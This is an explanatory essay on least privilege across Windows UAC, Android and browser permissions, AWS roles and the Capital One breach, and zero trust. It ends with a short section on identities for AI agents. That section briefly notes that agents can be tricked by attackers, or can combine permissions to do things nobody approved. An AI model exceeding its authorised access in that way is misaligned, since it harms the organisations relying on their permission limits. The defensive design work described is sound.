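Windows 7, released in 2009, reduced the number of prompts by letting selected Windows components gain administrator rights without user approval. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control UAC quick update*, under the new default users saw no prompt when they changed Windows settings, but still saw one when another company's program tried to change the system.

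In *Update on UAC*, DeVaan defended the choice with an experiment on two groups testing an early version, one with the new default and one that saw every prompt. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about 4 per cent of sessions with the new default and 15 per cent with all the prompts. The groups had similar rates of malware, but DeVaan didn't say how large the groups were, and the rates counted only malware that Microsoft's Defender program had removed.

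Critics of the test version pointed out that a program could turn UAC off without causing a prompt, because the control for UAC was itself a Windows setting. Readers of DeVaan's post asked for a prompt in that one case, and Microsoft agreed to add one before the release.

DeVaan also wrote that UAC "is not a security boundary". Microsoft uses *security boundary* to mean a separation it promises to maintain, so it treats any way around one as a security flaw to fix. It made no such promise about the separation between the two tokens. DeVaan said UAC was most useful as a prompt before people installed software and as pressure on developers. He considered a standard account the most effective protection against malicious software.

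spoofy (2025), in *Evolving the Windows User Model*, looks back on Windows 7 as a member of the Microsoft team that reviewed its replacement. The post says automatic elevation opened a huge hole in the Windows security model. It also identifies an older weakness in the two-token design: both tokens belong to the same account, with the same personal files and registry settings. A limited program could therefore change something that an elevated program would later read and act on. The elevated program was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, and the user might see no prompt at all.

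### Administrator Protection

In 2024, Microsoft announced Administrator Protection, a replacement for the two-token arrangement. With it, Ruth's ordinary programs run under her own account. When she approves an elevation, Windows runs the program under a hidden second account, with a name such as `admin_Ruth` and separate files and settings. She confirms with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, and Windows destroys the administrator token when the program exits. Administrator Protection also removes most automatic elevation.

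The 2025 post reports that Microsoft's own reviewers tested the new design against 79 known ways to bypass UAC, and it fully or partly blocked all but one. The test couldn't cover undiscovered methods. The reviewers expected more prompts than under Windows 7 but many fewer than under Vista, and they expected the feature to become the default eventually.

Separate accounts also make ordinary administration less convenient. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, an application's settings don't carry over between Ruth's normal and elevated sessions, and an elevated program may be unable to reach her network drives. Microsoft advises against the feature on machines that need Hyper-V, which runs virtual computers, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Many programmers use those tools, and programmers are presumably among the people who most often need administrator rights.

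Microsoft included the feature in an October 2025 update and then withdrew it. The new rollout began with an update described in Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026). By early October 2026, the annual release of Windows 11, version 26H2, included the feature but left it off by default, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026). Businesses could turn it on through their management tools. Microsoft was still testing a switch for everyone else.

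In earlier documentation, Microsoft called the separation a new security boundary and promised to fix any security bugs reported in it. In the August release note, the company says it does not classify the separation as a formal security boundary, though the separation makes gaining extra privileges harder. Twenty-five years after XP, most people who set up a Windows computer for themselves still get an administrator account, with UAC controlling access to its full rights.

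### Permission lists on Android

Android had the advantage of having no old desktop software to support. From its first release in 2008, it ran each app under a separate Unix user ID so that one app couldn't read another's files. To use anything sensitive, such as the contacts or the microphone, an app needed a permission that its developer had to list in the app's manifest. Users saw the list before installing the app and could either accept all of it or do without the app.

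This arrangement gave each app its own *H*, which Windows XP had never done. But developers wrote the lists, and they too noticed omissions sooner than surpluses. In 2011 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley measured the result with a tool called Stowaway:

1. They needed to know which Android functions required which permissions. The official documentation covered fewer than 80, so they called the functions automatically with many different inputs and recorded the permission checks. They found more than 1,200 functions that required a permission.
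2. Stowaway examined an app's compiled code and listed the functions it called.
3. It looked up the permissions those calls needed and compared them with the app's manifest.

About a third of the 940 apps had at least one permission that their code didn't use. Of those apps, 56 per cent had one unused permission and 94 per cent had four or fewer. Felt and her colleagues concluded that developers were generally trying to follow least privilege but had poor instructions. Some confused two permissions with similar names, some copied advice from online forums, and others asked for a permission they had used only in testing.

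Many developers mistakenly requested permission to use the camera because they confused permission with authority. Their apps only asked the phone's camera app to take a picture and return it. They did not need the permission themselves because the camera app already had it.

Stowaway included a permission in *N* if the app's code could use it, which was generous to developers. If a torch app contained advertising code that read the phone's location, Stowaway would count the location permission as necessary, although the torch works without it. The tool could also miss calls that an app made indirectly and wrongly report a permission as surplus. The figure of one third therefore measures mismatches between manifests and code. Measured against what users wanted the apps to do, the excess may have been considerably greater.

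Programmers often asked about permissions on online forums. In *Asking for (and about) Permissions Used by Android Apps*, Stevens, Ganz and colleagues attributed these questions to the difficulty of specifying policies correctly. In its early years Android added permissions mainly for new hardware instead of dividing existing ones more finely, and a growing share of popular apps held permissions they didn't use.

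*A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* suggests that users could in principle have discouraged developers from asking for too many permissions, because some may refuse to install such apps. In 2012 Felt and another group of colleagues tested whether users noticed permission requests by surveying 308 Android users online and observing 25 in a laboratory. In each study, 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. Only 3 per cent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

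Users saw these warnings often. Felt and others had found in 2011 that 93 per cent of free Android apps requested at least one permission that Google classed as dangerous. When two apps both came with a warning, reading the lists would rarely have helped someone choose between them. But a minority did read them, and about a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. These people might have put some pressure on developers even if most users ignored the lists.

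### Asking at run time

Apple's iPhone prompted users for permission when an app first tried to use certain resources, early on for location and from 2012 also for contacts, calendars and photographs. Android 6 adopted a similar scheme in October 2015 for its more sensitive permissions. A user could now install a messaging app, refuse it the microphone and still send text messages. Android users could also withdraw a permission later in the settings.

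A permission request made while an app is running has context that a list shown at installation lacks. If a map app asks for the phone's location just after the user presses "find me", the reason is obvious. But apps also read data when nobody is looking at them. Wijesekera and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how often this happened, shortly before Android 6 appeared.

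Researchers gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded every use of a protected resource. The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app requested access. After a week, the researchers showed participants some of these screenshots, explained what the app had requested, and asked whether they had expected the request and would have wanted to block it.

The phones had recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. About three quarters came when the user had no visible sign of the app, for example because the screen was off or the app was running in the background. No system could ask users about each request, and even one that asked only about the most sensitive data would have interrupted them roughly 200 times an hour. At least 80 per cent of participants wanted to block at least one request, and overall they considered more than a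 third of the requests invasive.

The figures suggest that people had preferences about their data, and that the permission lists they had accepted at installation didn't reflect those preferences. The figures don't predict how often people would refuse a real prompt, because no app stopped working when participants said no in the interview.

Android 6 avoided constant prompts by asking once and remembering the answer. But a remembered answer, like any remembered check, can become wrong when circumstances change. Someone who lets a taxi app read the phone's location while ordering a taxi may not expect it to do the same overnight. Android 10 let users allow location access only while an app was in use, and Android 11 let them allow it just once. Android 11 could also remove sensitive permissions from apps the user hadn't opened for several months, which reduced *H* without prompting the user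 again.

In a 2017 study of 131 people, Wijesekera and colleagues trained a classifier to predict users' permission decisions from their earlier decisions and the circumstances of each request. It matched the user's decision 96.8 per cent of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking only on first use. It could reduce prompts while respecting what people wanted, but it would also reproduce their mistakes because it learned from their choices.

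### Browser extensions

An *extension* is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking spelling. Early Firefox extensions ran with all the user's permissions. In a 2010 paper, Adam Barth, who had worked on Chromium's sandbox, and three colleagues compared the permissions that 25 popular Firefox extensions held with what their features needed.

A review of 25 Firefox extensions found that 22 did not need the full set of permissions, which included starting other programs and changing any of the user's files. But 19 used interfaces more powerful than their features required, so cutting their permissions would have meant changing their code or providing narrower interfaces. The sample was small, but Firefox gave every extension the same permissions, so the excess came from the browser's design.

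Google adopted the group's alternative for Chrome. Each extension has a part that works inside web pages with few privileges, and a separate core that can use the permissions listed in the extension's manifest. The manifest also lists the websites the extension may reach, under *host permissions*. A shopping extension could list just one shop's address. An extension that lists every address can read the user's email and bank pages, so Chrome warns during installation that the extension can read and change data on all websites.

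This is a broad power, but some extensions need it. A spelling checker has to see whatever page the user is writing on, and there is no way to know at installation which pages those will be. The narrower `activeTab` permission lets an extension read the current page only after the user clicks its button, and only until the user goes to another site. It works well for a tool that saves recipes but not for one that has to check every page automatically. Since 2018, Chrome users have also been able to restrict an extension to chosen sites or to pages where they click it.

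Manifest V3, which Chrome introduced in 2021 and had made compulsory by 2025, tightened the rules for extension developers. It requires them to list host permissions separately from other permissions and bans extensions from running code they download later, which reviewers could not have seen. Most extensions that block content, such as ad blockers, now give Chrome a list of rules, and Chrome applies them without showing the extension every request.

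Developers of blockers objected that fixed rules couldn't do everything their code had done. Privacy groups added that V3 still let an extension with broad host permissions observe the user's traffic, although the extension could no longer intercept that traffic in the old way. Both objections seem right. A blocker needs less access under the new interface, but an extension designed to watch people can still request more.

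Mozilla tried making host permissions optional in Firefox under V3, so that users would grant them after installing an extension. In 2024 it went back to granting them at installation, with a notice in the installation prompt. An extension that does nothing until the user finds a setting looks broken, and users complain to the developer. Google has also relied on reviewers, and its store's policy requires developers to request the narrowest permissions their features need. Reviewers can at least compare the requested permissions with the extension's code, which few users could do.

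### What it costs to refuse

Vista's prompts appeared after the user had started a task, and Android's lists just before the user obtained the app. In both cases refusing usually meant giving up something the user wanted, while the harm from accepting was uncertain and might never become visible. People who accepted every time generally got what they wanted. The prompts in effect trained them to go on accepting. (OpenAI's "approval fatigue" is a name for the same problem in coding agents.)

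| System | When the user decides | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Windows UAC | After starting a program or changing a setting | The program doesn't start, or the setting stays the same |
| Android before version 6 | Before installing an app | The user can't have the app |
| Android from version 6 | When the app first asks for a resource | Usually one feature |
| Chrome extension | Before installing it | The user can't have the extension |
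| Photo picker | While choosing a picture | Nothing beyond the picture |

People do refuse permission when they lose little by it. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and barred developers from withholding features from those who said no. Early industry counts varied widely but generally showed that most users refused. The wording of the request may have increased refusals, since few people would choose to let a company track them.

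The last row of the table is an example of a different approach. A *photo picker* is part of the operating system. When the user wants to send a picture, the system shows the photos, the user chooses one, and the app receives only that one. Chromium's file upload worked this way in 2008. In 2012 Franziska Roesner and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research proposed extending the method to cameras, location and other resources through buttons controlled by the operating system. Pressing the camera button would both take the picture and grant permission to take it.

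Users know what they are trying to do but seldom know which permissions a program needs to do it, while developers know the program but not what each user wants from it. Better wording in permission requests can't remove this difficulty, but a picker avoids it by relying only on what the user knows. However, a picker handles one choice at a time and someone has to be there to make it, so it can't supply permissions for a nightly backup or for an app that must warn its owner about a storm while she is asleep.

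## Overprivileged roles in cloud services

Most programs on rented servers run like the nightly backup, with nobody present to choose a file or answer a prompt, so somebody has to set their permissions in advance. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out storage and computers in 2006. At first each customer's account had a secret key that allowed any action in it, much like root on Unix. AWS introduced users with their own permissions in 2010. From 2012 customers could also give permissions to a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs on AWS's hardware. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud developed comparable systems. Customers could now limit a program to one operation on one file, but breaches and surveys suggest they seldom did.

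### How AWS decides a request

A *role* is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. AWS issues temporary credentials for it, and whoever presents them has the role's permissions until they expire. According to Security Magazine, a company can give a virtual machine a role, and the machine retrieves the role's credentials from a special internal address.

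An *identity policy* belongs to a user or role and lists what it may do. A *resource policy* belongs to a resource, such as a *bucket* (AWS's name for a storage container), and lists who may use it. In Lampson's access matrix, the first is a row and the second a column. Suppose a program asks to read a file in a bucket that belongs to the same account:

1. AWS gathers all the policies that apply to the request.
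2. If any of them explicitly denies the request, AWS refuses it, whatever the others allow.
3. If the company has set upper limits, AWS generally refuses anything outside them.
4. AWS looks for a statement that allows the request. For most resources, one such statement in either kind of policy is enough.
5. If no statement allows the request, AWS refuses it. This is default deny.

The second step lets a company rule out an operation everywhere, such as deleting audit records, without checking every other policy. The fourth step makes auditing harder. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the resulting permissions as the union of those granted by the role's own policy and the resource's policy, so an auditor who reads only the role's policy may miss permissions that a bucket's policy gives the role.

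### A wildcard policy and its repair

Suppose the program that prints invoices now runs on a virtual machine, and the invoices are in one bucket. A programmer in a hurry gives its role this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

S3 is AWS's storage service, and an asterisk is a *wildcard*, which matches anything. The policy therefore allows every S3 operation on every bucket and file in the account. S3 has well over 100 operations, including deleting files and making a bucket public. In an account with 700 buckets, that is roughly 70,000 pairs of operation and bucket. The total will grow without anyone editing the policy, because the wildcards cover any bucket the company creates later and any operation AWS adds.

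The program needs two of those pairs:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the program list the files in the invoice bucket, and the second lets it read them. The remaining wildcard covers only files in that bucket. If another program supplies the file names, the programmer can remove the first statement too. But the programmer has to know the bucket's name and the difference between listing and reading files. A mistake in either stops the printing, whereas the wildcard version works the first time.

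### Permission to hand out roles

AWS sorts operations into five classes, which *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lists as list, read, tagging, write and permissions management. Operations in the last class change what people and programs are allowed to do, so a single permission from it can be enough to obtain all the others. Suppose Tom's policy only lets him attach policies to users. He can't read any files at first, but he can give himself access to all of them by attaching AWS's ready-made administrator policy to himself.

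A less obvious route uses two permissions that programmers often have. One lets Tom start virtual machines, and the other lets him choose each machine's role. If he can choose any role, and the account has an administrator role for virtual machines, he can start a machine with that role, log in to it and collect its credentials. Nobody has edited a policy, but in Miller and Shapiro's terms he now has authority over the whole account, even though his own permissions don't cover most of it. The fix is to list the roles he may assign, such as the invoice printer's.

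### Capital One

In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications from storage that Capital One, an American bank, rented from AWS. A jury convicted Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, in 2022. The FBI agent on the case, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, describes three commands in a file that somebody had posted under her name:

1. The first obtained the credentials of a role belonging to the bank's firewall.
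2. The second used the role to list the bank's buckets, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied files from the buckets that the role had permission to read.

The component was a web application firewall, which inspects requests from the internet before they reach a website. Krebs on Security (2019), a security news site, reported that a configuration mistake let the intruder make the firewall forward a request to the internal address that provides credentials. The firewall was a confused deputy because it forwarded her request to an address she could not reach herself.

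The firewall presumably had to read its own settings and save its logs, but the bank's records suggest that it didn't need card applications. According to Martini, the firewall's role did not ordinarily list buckets, and between 1 January and 20 July 2019 it opened one of the stolen files only once, on the day of the theft. Krebs on Security reported that the role could read every file in every bucket. Martini says only that it could copy from certain buckets, but those held tens of millions of applications. If the role had been limited to settings and logs, the same trick would have exposed only those.

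Thompson had scanned millions of addresses for the same kind of weakness. According to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeal court's ruling on her sentence, she obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. She copied data "if the credentials permitted", so narrow roles may have protected some of the other organisations, though the court didn't say how many. She also used stolen credentials to start new servers and mine cryptocurrency on them, which added to the victims' AWS bills.

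The court put the number of Americans in the Capital One data at 98 million, and Computer Weekly gave a total of 106 million with Canadians included. The complaint's early count of about 120,000 Social Security numbers later rose to 140,000. Capital One paid an $80 million penalty. *Capital One Breach Conviction Exposes Scale of Cloud Entitlement Risk* (Morag, 2022) reports that it also paid $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits. Morag ran a company that sold tools to address overprivileged cloud roles, but court records support the figure. The *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2022) lists the lawyers' requested fee as $63.27 million, or 33.3 per cent of the fund, which implies a fund of about $190 million.

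The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, imposed the penalty for several failures. Its *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud in about 2015, and criticised its network controls, its handling of alerts and its internal audit. The order doesn't mention the role's permissions. The evidence that the role was overprivileged comes from the complaint and the bank's logs.

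### One supplier's tokens and 700 customers

AWS accepted the firewall role's credentials from an anonymity network unrelated to the bank's servers. Checking where each request comes from is part of an approach called zero trust. Many online services also connect to each other with *access tokens*, strings of characters that let one service use a customer's data in another without a password. Anyone with a copy of a token can usually use it.

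Salesloft, a maker of sales software, owned a website chat assistant called Drift. Many companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records and support requests. In August 2025 intruders stole the tokens for these connections and used them to export data from customers' accounts over about ten days. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. The intruders searched the stolen records for passwords and AWS keys, which could give them access to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet security company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the text of its support cases and replaced them all.

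A chat assistant needs to look up a visitor and record an enquiry. It presumably doesn't need to export years of support cases, but many customers' tokens allowed this. Each customer had given Drift broad access to one account, and Drift's token store held the access to all of them. Tokens can be narrower and expire sooner. GitHub, for example, can issue an app a token that lasts an hour and works only for named projects and operations. But a customer can ask for a narrow token only if the supplier has built its product to work with one.

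### How much of the permission goes unused

The most widely quoted measurement is in Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which found that identities (people or programs) used only 1 per cent of their permissions. The figure comes from more than 500 risk assessments across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Microsoft, which sold a product for removing unused permissions, didn't explain how it had chosen the organisations or calculated the average.

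The percentage depends heavily on the number of permissions granted. The three clouds offered over 40,000 permissions between them, and Microsoft classed more than half of all identities as "super admins", with every permission on every resource. An administrator who held 40,000 permissions and used 400 of them would score 1 per cent, although 400 different operations is a lot for one person. The score also falls whenever a provider adds a service, because a wildcard immediately grants the new permissions. The 1 per cent therefore mainly shows how common wildcards and ready-made administrator roles are. Removing the unused permissions would not necessarily remove 99 per cent of the risk.

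Other counts of used permissions are also low. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that over 90 per cent of identities used less than 5 per cent of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the share of permissions used at 2 per cent. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* quotes a figure of 5.3 per cent from Permiso, another security company. All of these companies had products to sell, and none of the figures distinguishes harmless unused permissions from dangerous ones. The 2023 report, published four years after the Capital One breach, includes a less famous but more informative finding that in over 70 per cent of AWS accounts, at least one virtual machine had access to every bucket.

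Programmers use GitHub to store code and run *workflows*, scripts that test or publish a project automatically. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects and judged 99.8 per cent of the workflows overprivileged. By their standard, a workflow should normally be able to read the project's code and publish the result, but not change the code.

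GitHub gave workflows write access by default, so the study mostly measured how few programmers had changed a setting. It also used the same general idea of *N* for every workflow, though some have a good reason to write, for example to correct the formatting of new code. The default still mattered because 97 per cent of the projects ran at least one plug-in whose author GitHub had not verified. GitLab, a competitor, gave its workflows no write access to the code unless a developer supplied a key. In February 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for new projects and organisations, but left existing ones unchanged.

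### Proving what a policy allows

An administrator can't test a policy by trying every possible request. In 2018 AWS researchers described Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into a logical formula and passes it to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the invoice printer, let *P*(*r*) mean that the policy allows request *r*, and *Q*(*r*) that *r* only lists or reads the invoice bucket. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

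*P*(*r*) ∧ ¬*Q*(*r*)

The solver looks for a request that the policy allows and the administrator didn't intend. For the wildcard policy, it might return a request to delete a payroll file. For the rewritten policy, it can prove that no such request exists. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's theorem doesn't apply here, because the solver examines one fixed policy and not every sequence of changes that might follow. For the same reason, this check alone won't find the virtual machine that Tom used to become an administrator. Somebody also has to write *Q*, a description of the job.

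### Upper bounds on roles

A company can also set a ceiling on permissions, either for one user or role with a *permissions boundary* or for everyone in an account with an organisation-wide policy. A role then normally has only the permissions that both its own policy and the ceiling allow. If the policy allows reading, writing and deleting, and the ceiling allows listing, reading and writing, the role can read and write. It can't list, because the ceiling only limits permissions and doesn't grant them.

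Ceilings make it safer to let people create roles. Tom's employer could require every role he creates to have a boundary that excludes permissions management, and forbid him to remove it. He could then write careless policies without making anyone an administrator. But for some kinds of principal, AWS lets a resource policy grant access that the boundary doesn't mention, so a company that needs certainty should use an explicit denial. A ceiling shared by a hundred roles can also allow each one many permissions it doesn't need, as Docker's standard filter does for containers.

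### Learning from the logs, and a job that runs once a year

Since 2021 AWS has had a tool, similar to `audit2allow` but on a larger scale, that writes a policy from up to 90 days of a role's activity. A policy written from the Capital One firewall's records for spring 2019 would have let the firewall's role list all the buckets, because the intruder had done so. At launch, the tool also left out permissions to read and write individual stored files, so programmers had to add them by hand.

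Other tools use the logs to find permissions to remove. Suppose a company's accounts program has a role that lets it send customers their statements on the 15th of each month and copy the year's totals to a tax archive every 31 January. If a tool checks the previous 90 days on 1 October, the logs will show the program sending statements but not copying to the archive, so the tool may suggest removing a permission the program needs in January.

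| Permission | Last use | Days ago | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts bucket | 15 September | 16 | In use |
| Write to the statements bucket | 15 September | 16 | In use |
| Write to the tax archive | 31 January | 243 | Unused |
| Delete from the accounts bucket | Never | – | Unused |

The last two rows get the same result, but only the deletion permission is actually unneeded. If the administrator removes both, the tax job fails four months later, on the day the company needs it. A 90-day check would find the tax permission in use only during the 90 days after the job runs, or about a quarter of the year. A 400-day check would find it in use, but would also keep permissions that an abandoned project last used the previous autumn. Giving the yearly job its own role wouldn't help either, because Microsoft defines an identity as inactive if it has used none of its permissions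 for 90 days, and recommends removing inactive users and roles.

The program does not need to write to the tax archive in October, so in one sense the tool is right. The administrator could remove the permission now and restore it for one day in January, either by putting dates in the policy or by approving a temporary role. But the administrator would have to know about the January job, which does not appear in the logs from July to September.

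## Zero trust and the checking of every request

AWS accepted Capital One's stolen credentials from an address unconnected to the bank. Inside their own offices, by contrast, companies had long let a machine reach internal services because of where it was plugged in. From about 2004, security engineers began to abandon this practice and proposed checking who was making each request, from what device and for which resource. This approach is now known as *zero trust*.

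### The trusted inside

In 2000 a typical company had a firewall that blocked most traffic from the internet, but a computer inside the firewall could usually connect to the file servers, the payroll database and everything else. Employees at home used a *virtual private network* (VPN), an encrypted connection that put their computers inside too. An intruder who took over the receptionist's PC could try one internal machine after another, which engineers call *lateral movement*.

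The Jericho Forum, a group of mostly European companies, formed in early 2004 to argue against relying on this boundary. It called the alternative *de-perimeterisation*. The 2005 conference paper *The Jericho Forum: De-perimeterisation of network resources* describes a design in which every system defends itself against network attacks, while shared services handle logins and permissions.

The name "zero trust" comes from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) takes its title from an old saying that a network should resemble an M&M, hard outside and soft in the middle. Its main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. The job gave him the clients' passwords, and criminals offered him $60 for each credit report. He left in 2000, but a laptop he had set up for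 them went on downloading reports until 2002. The US government estimated that the group stole about 30,000 identities. Cummings's *N* became empty when he left the company, but nobody reduced his *H* to match.

Kindervag wanted companies to secure every connection wherever it came from, enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all traffic. Two months later, *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA* (Kindervag, 2010) proposed dividing the network into small zones around a central gateway. He admitted that some of the technology didn't exist yet. He also named companies whose products might develop into such a gateway, including Palo Alto Networks, which he later joined.

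### Google removes the inside

According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page about the project, Google began its own redesign, BeyondCorp, after Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack on the company. Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who got past the perimeter had fairly easy access to the privileged internal network. Google therefore moved its internal applications to the internet and stopped giving the office network special access.

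An inventory service collected information about each company device, which the system used to set the highest *trust tier* the device could reach. The system reassessed a device whenever the device changed or stopped sending updates. For each request, an access control engine checked the tier and the user's credentials against the application's policy, then allowed or denied the request.

Google's employees could reach internal web applications only through a relay, the access proxy. *BeyondCorp: The Access Proxy* reports that every internal web service had to move behind it, and that other protocols, such as SSH, needed changes to employees' computers. In return, Google got a common log of all requests. Google says most of its staff use BeyondCorp every day. Few other companies could have rebuilt so much of their own software, so Google's success doesn't show that the change would be practical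 elsewhere.

### One request through the NIST architecture

NIST gave the approach a standard vocabulary in 2020. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust partly as an effort to enforce "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that may already contain an attacker. Their design has a *policy enforcement point*, which opens and closes connections, and a *policy decision point*, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. In one version of the design, a request from Ruth, who works in human resources, to open the staff database goes as follows:

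1. Software on her laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator. This software is half of the enforcement point. The other half is a gateway in front of the database.
2. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine gathers signals. They include Ruth's account and how she logged in, her location and the time, the laptop's software and missing updates, her usual behaviour, current reports of attacks, and the database's own requirements.
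4. The engine allows or refuses the request and records its decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sends the laptop and gateway what they need to connect, such as an address and a session key.
6. The two halves open an encrypted connection. It closes when Ruth finishes, when her time runs out or when a security alert makes the administrator end it.

The engine can require every signal to pass, or add up points for each. Suppose a company awards up to 50 points for proof of identity, 30 for the state of the device and 20 for normal behaviour, and the staff database requires 75. If Ruth's laptop lacks recent updates and earns only 10 of its 30 points, she can still score 80 and get in. A rule that required an updated laptop would have stopped her. Scoring is more convenient for Ruth, but it would also admit an intruder who passed the other checks using the same outdated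 laptop.

The engine may also consider earlier requests. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An engine that evaluates each request separately might allow them all, while one that keeps a history could raise an alert. Both would probably miss a thief who took 25 records a day.

### Complete mediation and remembered answers

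Zero trust applies complete mediation to a network. Rose and colleagues say resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point, which matches the first requirement for a reference monitor. They also recommend keeping the decision components on a separate network so that ordinary machines can't tamper with them, which matches the second. The third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely, has no counterpart. A policy engine that relies on device inventories, login systems and outside threat reports has a very large trusted computing base.

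A zero trust system may also not check every request. Rose and colleagues describe granting access for each session, and they allow the requester to have been checked only "sometime recently". Once Ruth's session is open, the gateway may pass hundreds of database queries without another check by the policy engine. If one gateway protects a whole data centre, a session may also expose systems that she has no reason to see.

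Shorter sessions reduce this problem. If a company withdraws someone's access at a random moment during an eight-hour session, the surplus access lasts four hours on average. Checking again every five minutes cuts the average to two and a half minutes, but it requires 96 checks per session, or 960,000 a day for 10,000 employees, and work stops if the policy engine fails. Rose and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how often to repeat the check, balancing security against usability and cost.

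### Programs that log in by themselves

Most of the signals that help to identify Ruth are weak or missing when the nightly backup program makes a request.

| Signal | Ruth | Nightly backup program |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Password and a second factor, such as a security key | Often a stored key that anyone can copy |
| Time of request | Office hours | 2 a.m., as usual |
| Amount of data | 20 to 30 records a day | Everything, every night |
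| Response to a doubtful request | Ask her to log in again | Nobody is there to ask |

Programs traditionally used *service accounts*, which belong to no particular person. Administrators rarely changed the passwords or keys for these accounts, because doing so could break a forgotten program that also used them. Until 2022, Kubernetes automatically created a token with no expiry date for every service account. A company could require a second factor from every employee who logged in to a database and still leave a key to that database in a script.

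A *workload identity* replaces the stored key with a name that the surrounding system verifies. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, a small service on the server uses the operating system to identify the calling program, then checks it against a list that an administrator has registered. The list might identify the program in a certain container as the invoice printer, for example. The program then receives a certificate in that name, often valid for about an hour. It and the other services present their certificates to each other, and each program gets a new certificate before the old one expires.

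A thief who copies the certificate and its private key can use them only until the certificate expires. An intruder who controls the program, or can trick it, as happened at Capital One, may be able to keep getting new ones. A workload identity also shows only which program is calling, so somebody still has to decide what the invoice printer may do.

Rose and colleagues called authenticating the software that administers a zero trust network "an open issue". NIST's later practice guide includes demonstrations for services that call other services.

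### How far organisations have gone

In January 2022 the White House budget office ordered US federal agencies to meet zero trust goals by the end of September 2024. Agencies had to give staff logins that resist phishing, encrypt web traffic inside their own networks, and consider at least one signal about the device when authorising a user. Each also had to make at least one internal system safely usable from the internet without a VPN. An agency could meet these goals and still give its staff far more permissions than they needed.

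The research firm Gartner reported in April 2024 that 63 per cent of organisations in a worldwide survey had fully or partly adopted a zero trust strategy. For most of these organisations, the strategy covered half or less of their systems. Rose and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that most organisations would run zero trust alongside older designs indefinitely.

The label may also have inflated the counts. Balaouras, in *Zero Trust security*, writes that sellers' hype made security managers wonder whether the term was just a buzzword. Her employer, Forrester, coined the term and has an interest in defending it, so the admission is probably fair. NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) describes working systems that the agency and its partners built from commercial products. That is good evidence that organisations can build the architecture, though the guide gives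 little evidence of how many attacks such systems stop or how many permissions they remove.

### Agents as principals

An AI agent needs an identity like any other program, but its requests are less predictable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that common login standards such as OAuth rely on software behaving predictably and acting for a single principal.

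NIST has mostly asked questions about agents so far. In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker wasn't allowed to do. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST invited comments on how agents should prove their identity and receive authority from users, and on how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions.

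Microsoft, which sells identity and security products, published more definite advice in July 2026. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose, with roles for particular tasks and extra permissions that expire. Every service an agent calls should check the agent's permissions again instead of relying on the component that sent the request. Microsoft also advises companies to examine each agent's combined permissions, because an agent that can read email, files and a code repository may look harmless in each system but be able to use them together to do something nobody approved.

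Cloudflare, which also sells such products, put forward a stricter design in August 2026. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, gives every task its own short-lived credential and an upper limit on permissions, which is the intersection of four sets:

*C* = *T* ∩ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *R*

Here *T* is an approved template for the task, *U* is what the person or system that started the task may do, *A* is what the agent service may do, and *R* is what the owners of the resources allow. The agent's permissions can shrink during the task but never grow. If the agent needs more permissions, somebody has to authorise a new task.

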